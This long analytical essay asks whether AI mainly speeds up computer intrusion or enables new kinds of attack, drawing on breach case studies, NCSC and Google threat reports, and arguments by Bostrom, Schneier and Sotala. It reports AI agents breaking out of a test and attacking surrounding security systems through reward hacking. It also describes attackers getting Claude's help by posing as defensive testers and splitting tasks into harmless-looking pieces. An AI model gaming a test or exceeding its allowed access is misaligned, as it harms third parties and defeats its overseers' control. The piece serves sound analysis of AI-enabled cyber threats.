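# Does advanced AI mainly speed up hacking, or does it make new kinds of attack possible?

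## How a break-in works, and what "faster" and "new" mean

Computer intrusion, or hacking in the everyday sense, means getting into a computer system without permission, usually to steal data, spy, extort money or cause damage. For most of its history, it has depended on skilled people to find a way in, write or obtain the tools, and steer the attack by hand. Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and program code, can now do some of this work, and informed people disagree about what this changes. Some think AI mainly lets attackers do familiar things faster, more cheaply and against more targets. Others think it makes possible attacks that skilled people could not carry out, and a third group thinks a large enough increase in speed amounts to a new capability.

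Weighing those positions requires a fixed meaning for "faster" and "new", and a real break-in is the easiest place to get one.

### One intrusion, step by step

In the early hours of 14 May 2021, criminals used a program called Conti to encrypt computers across Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), and demanded a ransom. The HSE, which has 54 acute hospitals and over 70,000 devices, switched off all its IT systems, and many of its staff went back to pen and paper. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, traces the attack back eight weeks.

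Security specialists call the steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal an attack chain. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, divides the chain by what the attacker wants to achieve at each step. The first is reconnaissance, the gathering of information for planning. Attackers can use computation to scan thousands of machines for weak points, but they also need knowledge of what a weak point looks like. The Irish attackers seem to have done little reconnaissance; PwC remarked that a more sophisticated attack might have involved gathering intelligence in advance.

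The attackers got their first access by emailing an HSE employee a malicious Excel file on 16 March, which the employee opened on 18 March. This is social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into granting access or taking an action. Because this step depended on the employee, a faster computer would not have shortened the attackers' two-day wait.

An intruder who doesn't want to depend on a person can look for a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The 2017 breach at the American credit-reporting company Equifax, which exposed the data of some 148 million people, began with an exploit. According to a case summary from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the flaw in a piece of web software called Apache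 Struts became public on 7 March, and two days later Equifax's security team told staff to install the fix. Staff missed one system. By 10 March, according to SecureWorld's account of a US government audit, unidentified people were scanning the company's machines for the flaw, and the attack proper began on 13 May. By then the flaw was a known vulnerability, meaning one that has been published, usually with a fix that some systems have not yet installed. A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before a fix exists. An attacker can look up a known vulnerability, but someone has to discover a zero-day before anyone can use it.

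In Ireland, the attackers set up their software on 23 March to survive a restart of the employee's machine. On 31 March the HSE's antivirus program detected two tools there: Cobalt Strike, which controls compromised machines remotely, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. The HSE had set the program to monitor only, so it blocked neither. Investigators found no significant activity from 1 April to 6 May, which was 36 of the 57 days between infection and ransom demand.

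The attackers still lacked authority inside the network. Access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine which user or program may do what, limited them at first to what one employee's account could do. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that attackers can often enter and explore a network with ordinary access but need higher permissions to achieve their goals, and that they commonly get them through system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. MITRE calls gaining these permissions privilege escalation. On 7 May the attackers used highly privileged HSE accounts for the first time. An intruder with such credentials doesn't need to break access control, because the system treats the intruder as an administrator.

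The rest of the attack took a week. Between 8 and 12 May the attackers moved from machine to machine ("lateral movement") and reached seven hospitals. At one hospital they repeatedly failed to log on, then probably used a known vulnerability that the hospital had not patched. On 12 and 13 May they opened folders, bundled files into archives and visited file-sharing sites, which are the usual signs of data theft. At one in the morning on 14 May they ran the encrypting program. PwC judged that their techniques and software were relatively well known.

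The HSE was also poorly prepared to resist the attack. Several of its operators, the people who run or administer a computer system, had seen alerts but had not opened an investigation. PwC recommended that the HSE harden its outer boundary. Hardening a system means configuring and patching it more thoroughly than is usual, so that it resists attack. Equifax had been careless in a different way. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) describes how the intruders found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them into 48 unrelated databases. They ran 9,000 queries on those databases during the attack, which lasted 76 days.

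Greater speed would have shortened only some stages of the Irish attack. A faster intruder might have finished the active week of work in May in a day or less, and could have skipped the idle month. The wait for an employee to open an attachment would have been about as long.

### Speed, scale and new capability

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that superhuman intelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster. It defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects working together, which is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but isn't necessarily faster or better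 at the tasks they can do. The summary compares these forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

All three have a counterpart in hacking. Speed means doing a known attack task in less time than a skilled person needs. Scale means running many attacks or attempts at once, at low cost for each. New capability means succeeding at an attack that a skilled human team could not carry out even with ample time and money. The match is loose in one respect, since Bostrom was writing about minds that surpass ours in general, and a program can find software flaws very quickly without being a superintelligence.

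Speed and scale help an attacker in different ways. Scale helps most when the attempts are independent of each other, such as sending the same deceptive email to ten thousand people or running the same scan on a million machines. It helps much less within a single intrusion, where the steps of the attack chain happen in order and nobody can move to a second machine before getting into a first. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates this with the task of finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side may be only a little faster than one.

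It is less clear whether either can substitute for quality. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) argues that AI systems, like people, cannot reach intelligent conclusions by calculating every possibility, and have to learn the regularities of a subject instead. Any large program has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a good attacker needs some sense of where to look. Bostrom, though, held that the three forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is good at now, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. So a fast enough researcher of ordinary talent might in time work out how to become a better one.

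The word "capability" can also mislead. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, distinguishes "throughput uplift", which is greater speed and scale, from "capability uplift", which is an improvement in skills that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks. Under this definition, a novice who repeats an expert team's attack with a model's help has had capability uplift. But the expert team could already carry out the attack, so it is new only to the novice. It is therefore not evidence of a new capability in the strict sense, though it matters a great deal to the novice's victims.

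### Three grades of novelty

Attacks can also be new to very different degrees. The least new is a **new instance** of a known type of flaw. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site's code puts whatever a visitor types straight into such a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database carry it out. Rodriguez and colleagues list cases of this "SQL injection" from 2008 (the payment processor Heartland), 2015 (the telecoms company TalkTalk) and 2024 (a campaign called GambleForce). The attackers had to find a particular hole each time, but the technique was already known. A zero-day can also be a new instance, because a flaw that nobody has published may still be of a type described in textbooks.

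A **new technique or combination** can get past a defence that holds against existing methods. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in June 2017, combined two methods that were already public: EternalBlue, an exploit that let it spread between Windows machines without anyone's help, and password theft of the kind Mimikatz performs. Microsoft had issued a fix for the EternalBlue flaw that March, so patched machines resisted the exploit, but an administrator's password stolen from one unpatched machine would give the program access to the patched ones around it. The program used against the HSE could not spread by itself in this way, which PwC counted as lucky for Ireland.

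The most novel kind of attack is a **new class of attack**, which exploits a kind of weakness that defenders had not been guarding against at all. Spectre, which researchers announced in January 2018, is an example. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and executing those instructions early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of fast memory. By timing certain memory reads, an attacker can work out from those traces what secret data the processor handled. The program under attack may contain no ordinary bug, because the weakness is in a processor design that manufacturers had relied on for about two decades.

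The borders between these grades are not sharp. In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham described a method that became known as return-oriented programming. Operating systems had begun to refuse to run code that an attacker had smuggled into memory. Shacham showed that short fragments of the program's own code, each ending in a "return" instruction, could be enough to build whatever behaviour the attacker wanted. The flaw that let the attacker in was of a very old type, so this looks like a new technique. But it also overturned the assumption that blocking an attacker's code would prevent the behaviour he wanted, so one could call it a new class. Anyone who grades an AI system's attack for originality will face the same difficulty.

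People came up with every one of these, so whether an attack is original is a separate question from whether it shows a new capability. A model that discovered something as original as Spectre would have done remarkable work, but human researchers have done work of that kind too. An attack assembled entirely from old ideas could count as a new capability if it required fitting together more pieces than any team could manage.

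### The human team with enough time

An AI system adds a new capability if it does something that a skilled human team could not do, given enough time and money. The team may use ordinary software, but no AI. If the team could do it, the AI system has contributed speed, scale or a lower price.

Rodriguez and colleagues come closest to putting this into practice. They asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Irish and Equifax cases. For each phase, the experts estimated direct expenses and the working days that a Google specialist of median skill would need without AI tools. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year. Preparing the tools and exploits averaged about 36 per cent of the total cost, or some $207,000, equivalent to five months of one person's work at that rate. Installing the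 software on the victim's machines averaged about 3 per cent. A single case can change these averages greatly. The final phase, in which attackers carry out their aim, averaged $525,000 with the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 in the sample and $16,500 without it.

The survey has two limits as a guide to what is humanly possible. People had already carried out all thirteen attacks, so the attacks were known to be possible, and the experts estimated only what it would take to carry them out. The experts also worked from detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done. Repeating a known attack is easier than finding one, so a fair test has to establish whether the team could have found the attack without first seeing it.

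The word "enough" is harder to define. Suppose finding a certain flaw would take 10,000 person-years of reading code, or a century for a hundred people. Under a literal reading of the test, humans can find it, though most of us would say that they can't. Taken to its extreme, the literal reading makes the test useless, because a team with pencils could in principle work through any computation that a machine performs, given enough centuries. "Ample" therefore has to mean an amount of work that a real organisation could commit to, such as several hundred specialists for several years, which is roughly what a well-funded state agency might manage. Any such figure is a matter of judgement, and cases near it will stay disputable.

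Targets also change while the attacker works. A team that needs a year to exploit a flaw will fail, whatever its budget, if the defenders fix the flaw in a week, but it would succeed if the flaw stayed open all year. Whether an attack counts as possible can therefore depend on whether one assumes that the target stays the same, and much of the argument over whether speed amounts to a new capability is about whether to make that assumption.

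Finally, showing that humans can't carry out an attack is much harder than showing that they can, which takes only one success. The fact that nobody has done it yet is weak evidence. Processors vulnerable to Spectre were on sale for about twenty years before anyone described the attack, and then more than one group of researchers found it independently at about the same time. Better evidence would be that strong teams had spent a known amount of effort on the same target and failed. A cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attackers or defenders, makes that comparison possible in principle because people and models can attack identical copies of it.

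## The case that AI mainly brings speed, scale and lower cost

The agencies and companies that investigate real break-ins mostly agree that AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, but that the attacks themselves have changed little. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, has held this view since January 2024, when it expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years through the "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods. In an assessment the following year, the NCSC listed what attackers were almost certainly using AI for, all of which they did before they had AI: researching victims, finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, deceiving people, producing basic malware (malicious software) and sorting through stolen data.

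In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors and unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. In the year to the end of August, which the review covers, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, supported the victims in 337 of them, and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A summary by the British technology trade association, techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, reports that the NCSC saw attackers use AI in real incidents, but that the AI did not make a new class of attack possible in any of them. Most successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and even intruders linked to foreign states often got in through flaws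 that the victim had not yet patched.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, nevertheless expects "an unprecedented rise" in incidents. He told organisations that this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports. He blamed vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a far larger scale. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a separate assessment published with the review, looks ahead to 2028. By then, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the agency expects states to be able to use AI in their cyber operations, and thinks that criminals will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. These forecasts are about who will use AI and against whom, and neither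 requires a new kind of attack.

Other official bodies have reached similar conclusions. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, expect AI to intensify existing activity rather than simply replace it with new methods, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, notes growing evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to assist their operations. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, also takes the view that AI mainly brings speed, scale and lower cost.

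Google's threat intelligence group, which publishes a quarterly account of attackers' use of AI, takes the same position even though it has reported some of the most advanced cases. In November 2026 it wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and gave stolen passwords and unpatched systems as examples (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). It said that attackers could now exploit these weaknesses faster and at greater scale. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said much the same, but added "for the most part" (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*).

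In *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, members of Google's group also came close to applying the test of whether a human team with enough time could do the same. They argued that most of the uses they had seen were available by other means or to anyone with enough resources, since people could already edit pictures, translate deceptive emails and learn technical skills. They made an exception for deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings of real people.

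These are all claims about what attackers have done so far, or forecasts for the next few years. Nobody quoted here claims that AI could never produce a new kind of attack, and the NCSC warned in its 2025 assessment that "technical surprise is likely". The NCSC's finding also covers only new classes of attack, so AI could still have produced new instances or new combinations of known methods in some of the 337 incidents.

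### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their behaviour to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the account holders used AI at every stage from reconnaissance to the final damage. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3 per cent of the accounts (about 560) did.

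This fits the view that AI speeds up existing work, since people wrote malware by hand for decades. But a catalogue of known methods is poorly suited to finding unknown ones, because analysts will tend to file an unusual combination under the category it most resembles unless they separately record what doesn't fit. The study also counts accounts rather than successful attacks, and someone who gets a model to write malware may never manage to use it.

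Individual campaigns show more clearly what the AI contributed. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its members told Claude they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests, and they broke the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude scanned the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, tried out stolen credentials and sorted the data it collected.

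Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work for the hacking group GTG-1002, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate people could not have matched by hand. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, though. The group relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. A well-staffed intelligence agency could have carried out every step with its own people, but using Claude saved GTG-1002 most of that labour and let it work on many targets at once.

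The attacker in Amazon's account of February 2026 seems to have been much less skilled. Amazon described a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices. The attacker looked for firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet and got in with weak or reused passwords where the owner had not required a second proof of identity. When a target was well defended, the attacker generally moved on to an easier one. In Google DeepMind's terms, this was capability uplift for the attacker, who probably could not have run such a campaign without AI, although an expert team could have.

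In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a case that shows how AI can speed up an attack. A suspected criminal who had broken into one organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass password-theft campaign from there. The campaign took less than six hours from planning to execution and exposed thousands of third-party credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The AI ran the scanning and fixed errors without anyone stepping in. Nobody timed a human team on the same job, so the exact saving is unknown, but six hours would be fast for a person working by hand just to plan and build such a system.

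Later campaigns in 2026 used AI to reach large numbers of victims. In August, attackers broke into customers' installations of PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that they used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets, and then attacked hundreds of organisations. Another campaign, which began on 25 September, targeted over 1,200 websites and breached about 100. The attackers spent about $5,000 on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually charge, or roughly $4 for each site they tried and $50 for each one they breached. The full cost was higher because it included the attackers' time and equipment, but even several times $50 would be little to pay for access to someone else's system.

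A few attackers have also used old techniques to exploit AI tools. Google described a group with suspected links to North Korea, which it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, that broke into cryptocurrency companies and changed the settings of an AI coding assistant. Whenever an employee started the assistant, it downloaded a hidden program that gave the attackers access. Making a legitimate program launch a malicious one is an old technique, but few defenders would have thought to watch an AI assistant's settings file.

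### An agent that turned fixes into attacks

The case that comes closest to an attack without people is exploit_agent, which Google described on 16 November 2026. Google's researchers found the system on a server left exposed to the internet. It connected several language models, some commercial and some running locally, to follow updates to popular web applications. When a developer released a fix, exploit_agent compared the old and new code to identify the flaw, then drafted an exploit and ran it. The same server held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in, including one that removed other attackers' tools. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

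Some coverage claimed more than Google's own words support. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described an attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. But he quotes Google as saying only that attackers had used such tools to fully automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which leaves out much of the attack chain, such as choosing whom to attack and deciding what to do with stolen data. Google did not disclose the number of victims or explicitly tie any exploit written by the system to the stolen data, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, went further in an interview with Information Age, calling it the first example her group had identified of an attacker using language models to automate everything from finding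 the flaw to gaining unauthorised access.

Developers had already fixed the flaws that exploit_agent attacked. Security specialists have long compared old and new versions of a program to find the flaw a fix was meant to remove, and attackers have long used the same method against people who are slow to update. The new part was that no person had to compare the versions or write the exploit. Google also found that the attack systems now in circulation mainly exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

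Google's monthly counts of zero-days fit less well with the claim that attackers only go after known weaknesses. Google Cloud counted 90 in 2025, or between seven and eight a month. Earlier in 2026 the average was 11 a month, and in August the count reached 22. If AI is behind the rise, attackers are using it to find unpublished flaws as well as to reuse old ones.

The counts don't establish that, however. They include every zero-day that Google knew attackers had exploited, whether a person or a model found it. August is also a single month, and one well-equipped attacker can add several flaws to the total at once. Google found that vulnerability disclosures also nearly doubled between January and August, so at least part of the change may come from more people, including defenders, looking for flaws. Even if AI found all the additional zero-days, the increase would mean that they had become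 easier to find. It would not by itself mean a new kind of attack, since most zero-days are new instances of familiar types.

### Why attackers would keep to old methods

A criminal group with an AI system able to invent new attacks would have little reason to use it while the old attacks still worked, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. According to the NCSC, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began by one of four routes that were in use long before language models: attacks on public-facing applications, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote access services.

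In Rodriguez and colleagues' survey, preparing one damaging attack without AI cost an average of $207,000. The campaign of 25 September spent $50 a site on tokens, and at that rate the same money would pay for breaching more than 4,000 websites. The comparison is crude, because the damaging attacks in the survey were worth far more to the attackers than an ordinary website would be. But a criminal who sells stolen data or demands ransoms can make a living from easy victims, while research into new attacks may produce nothing.

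A new method also loses value when an attacker uses it, because each use gives defenders a chance to notice the flaw and fix it. Once they do, the attacker has to find another. Weak passwords and slow updates remain available because people keep setting up new systems badly. An attacker who has a new method therefore has reason to save it for a target that is both valuable and well defended.

Attackers switch between old methods as some become easier to use. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, attackers got in through third-party software in 44.5 per cent of intrusions in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9 per cent in the first half. The share that relied on weak or missing passwords fell from 47.1 to 27.2 per cent. The software attacks mainly used known vulnerabilities, and Google suggested that attackers were choosing faster, more automated routes. The figures cover only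 a subset of what Google observed among its cloud customers, so the shift may not be as large elsewhere. But a shift in this direction is what we would expect if automation had made known flaws easier to exploit.

Some attackers use AI to work with vulnerabilities that are already known. Google saw a few experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains a digest of more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which a Chinese website had collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on is meant to make the model examine code as an experienced specialist would. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts asking a model to analyse published vulnerabilities and check whether the exploits for them worked. Google thought that the resulting collection would be impractical to manage without AI. A person could have checked each item in it, so the AI gave the group scale.

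AI also remains unreliable at producing working exploits. On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a language used on many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits for those flaws then appeared online, but they did not work, and many had probably come from language models. A tested method against an unpatched machine is a safer choice for a criminal who needs results quickly.

### How much the field evidence can show

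This explanation of why attackers keep to old methods also weakens the argument it supports. If attackers would use old methods whether or not their AI could invent new ones, then their use of old methods is weak evidence of what the AI can do. It is evidence that AI can't invent new methods only to the extent that attackers would otherwise have used such methods where investigators could see them, and there is little reason to think that criminals looking for easy victims would have. Attackers who need to get into one particular hardened network have more reason to use new methods, but these attackers, often spies, also take the most care to avoid being seen.

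New classes of attack are also so rare that their absence in a single year is unsurprising. Suppose, generously, that AI played a part in all 337 of the NCSC's incidents and that investigators examined each one thoroughly. Finding no new class in 337 cases would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one in 110. Human attackers have never come near that rate. Discoveries like Spectre are years apart, and researchers usually make them rather than criminals. So the NCSC would probably have found no new class even if AI systems were as inventive as the best people in the field. The incident data do show that new classes of attack were not a significant cause of harm in Britain that year, which is what an organisation deciding how to spend its security budget most needs to know.

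Investigators can only count what they detect, and luck has played a large part in detection. Google found exploit_agent, and another system managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys, because their owners had left servers open. Attack tools of this kind currently give up stealth for speed. A careful attacker with a better system would leave less evidence, and investigators might mistake the attack for the work of a skilled human team.

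Many attackers also work with weaker models than the leading laboratories have. Google described the price of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI seriously. The NCSC has seen Russian groups adapt freely available models rather than develop their own. Field cases involving such models show only a lower limit on what AI can do in an attack. Some attackers do use leading models, which narrows the gap. GTG-1002 used a commercial Claude model, and exploit_agent was connected to several leading ones. Resellers also sell stolen access on a black market for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, and Mandiant has handled cases in which thieves ran up more than $100,000 in a day on a victim's account. Controlled tests such as the UK government's Zero Energy test don't depend on which models attackers can get, because the testers choose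 the model and the target.

The field evidence also goes out of date quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported in February that AI had made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last months of 2025. In September it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By mid-November it had found exploit_agent, and it expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. Such attacks would not necessarily be new in kind, since a system could run every step of a familiar attack by itself. But anyone who took the September finding as a limit on what attackers could do would have been wrong within about two months.

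### A zero-day exploit that AI helped to make

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI only speeds up known attacks. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use the exploit together against large numbers of victims. Google discovered it beforehand and worked with the software's maker on the flaw, which may have prevented the attack.

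The flaw was in a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web page. The program could require two-factor authentication, in which a user gives a password and then a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Its developer had written in an exception that let a user log in without the second proof, and an attacker could exploit it. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, which in practice criminals would have had to steal or buy.

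Google inferred that AI was involved from the style of the exploit. The script had long, tutorial-like explanations, a neat textbook layout, and a severity score that the model appeared to have made up. Google had high confidence that a model had helped to find the flaw and weaponize it, and did not believe that the model was its own Gemini. The style is better evidence that a model helped write the exploit than that it helped find the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. This way of spotting AI also works only on careless attackers, since Google might have recorded an ordinary zero-day if the criminals had tidied up the script.

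Common automated tools would probably have missed the flaw. Some feed a program large amounts of unusual input and watch for a crash, while others trace how data moves through the code towards operations known to be dangerous. Neither kind would find anything wrong here, because the program ran exactly as its developer had written it. The developer had trusted the wrong thing, and noticing this meant comparing the purpose of the login check with the exception to it. Google thinks leading language models are good at this kind of reading, though they still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations.

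A skilled person could also have found the flaw by reading the code, which was public. Reviewers have long found misplaced exceptions in login systems, so the exploit was a new instance of a known type of flaw, the lowest of the three grades of novelty. Nothing suggests that a human team would have needed unusual time or money to find it. The exploit does count against a stronger claim sometimes attached to the official view, that AI helps attackers only with weaknesses defenders already know about. An organisation that had installed every available update would still have been vulnerable if the criminals had one of its passwords.

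## The case that AI gains new kinds of capability

A careful reviewer could have found the login flaw that criminals planned to exploit in May 2026. The argument that AI will bring new kinds of attack doesn't depend on cases like that one. It starts from how much human hackers have left undiscovered, and from how well hacking suits the way AI systems learn. Different writers have supplied the parts, which fit together like this:

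1. Human hackers are far from the limit of what there is to find.
2. Software follows exact rules, and an attacker can quickly learn whether an attempt has worked.
3. In other fields, AI systems trained on quick and exact feedback have found strategies that people missed.
4. So AI systems trained to hack will find attacks that people would not.

Even if the premises are true, they don't establish a new capability in the strict sense, because people might miss an attack that a skilled team would have found if it had looked. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything supports the stronger claim that some attacks are beyond such a team.

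### Solutions that nobody anticipated

Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security, made an early version of the case in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. His definition of hacking includes finding loopholes in tax codes and financial rules. He argued that AI systems search through more types of solution than people do, including complicated ones that people haven't considered. He also argued that they lack the human sense of what a task is for, so they sometimes reach a goal in a way their designers didn't intend, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. In one simulation, an AI system that was supposed to run to a distant finish line made itself very tall and fell across it. A robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to stop bumping into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no bump sensors at the back.

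Schneier thought an AI system could invent a hack only if someone gave it a goal and put the rules of its environment into a form a computer can process, and if it got feedback on how well it was doing. Most human institutions are too ambiguous to meet these conditions fully, as chess does, and he expected that ambiguity to protect them for a while.

Software meets these conditions better than a tax code does, because an attacker can often get a copy of the program and test attacks on it repeatedly. The feedback can also be very detailed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on one of its models, describes ExploitBench, a test in which a model attacks V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code, through making it crash, to running code of the attacker's choice. A model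 trained on a checklist like this could learn from partial successes.

Such a checker works even when nobody knows the method in advance. If a tester hides a secret in a protected part of a machine and the model reads it out, the attack has worked, whatever method the model used. In principle, researchers could have set up that test for Spectre years before anyone knew that processors leaked data this way. But some tests deliberately exclude unexpected methods. ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges based on known flaws, gives credit only when an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw. This is a sensible way to measure a particular skill, but it counts a successful attack through a new route as a failure.

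ExploitGym also produced a real case of reward hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company later simulated the same situation, and that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests.

A person could have thought of each of these solutions, though nobody had asked for them. A child might suggest falling across the finish line. The solutions are good evidence that AI systems will try things people overlook, but much weaker evidence that they will find things people can't. A game developer who commented on Schneier's essay agreed that AI systems are very good at finding holes in the rules of games, but called it sleight of hand to generalise from games to the real world. The objection is stronger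 against Schneier's predictions about finance than against those about software, since a program running on a known machine is a lot like a game.

### How much room there is above human experts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make the broadest case that human intelligence is far from the limit. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine had to switch a thousand times in a row to do the work of one neural signal, it could process a million signals a second and think 10,000 times faster than a person. It would also never sleep, and it could copy itself and share experience between the copies. They add that the quality of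 its thinking could improve, and that strong superiority in only one or two respects might give it a decisive advantage.

They don't discuss computer security there, and their argument doesn't apply directly to hacking. Thinking faster and making copies increase speed and scale, so only their point about the quality of thinking bears directly on new kinds of attack. Better thinking also helps an attacker only if there are undiscovered attacks to find, and some barriers, such as well-made encryption, may hold however intelligent the attacker is.

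Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* suggests that a machine might predict the results of actions better than human experts can. He argues that experts learn to recognise patterns and use them to simulate in their heads what an action would lead to. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that these simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Computer models already handle tens of thousands of variables, though Sotala expects that combining many different kinds of knowledge in one simulation would take much more computing power.

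This could matter a great deal for attacks that combine several small flaws, each harmless alone. Suppose a large program has 300 minor flaws, and the only way in uses one particular set of four. There are about 331 million possible sets of four. Checking them all at an hour each would take 300 specialists, working 2,000 hours a year, about 550 years, so a competent team would dismiss most sets at a glance and spend its time on the promising ones. A machine that found the right four because it was better at judging which sets were promising would have an advantage in quality, while one that just checked them faster would have an advantage in speed. Also, Klein's limit applies to one person thinking without help, and a team can keep track of the flaws using notes and ordinary software.

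Quick feedback in hacking doesn't by itself show that people have left much room for improvement. Sotala draws on a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters perform well, while intelligence analysts and parole officers perform badly. The successful professions tend to get quick, objective feedback on similar tasks. Hacking software looks much more like chess than like deciding on parole, so a machine should be able to learn it. But people learn from the same feedback, so the fields in which machines learn fastest will often be those in which human experts are already good.

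Board games have shown that even good experts can be far from the limit of what is possible. Sotala gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that played Go against the champion Lee Sedol and made moves that professionals watching the match considered creative and novel. Go players had missed good moves despite centuries of practice and a clear result at the end of every game.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that the world itself limits what intelligence can do, because errors accumulate as one predicts further ahead, until more computation no longer helps. Sotala accepts this but sees no reason to think people are already close to the limit. He notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. Lawrence's point matters more for a live network, where staff change settings and react to what they see, than for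 a program on a known machine, which usually does the same thing given the same input.

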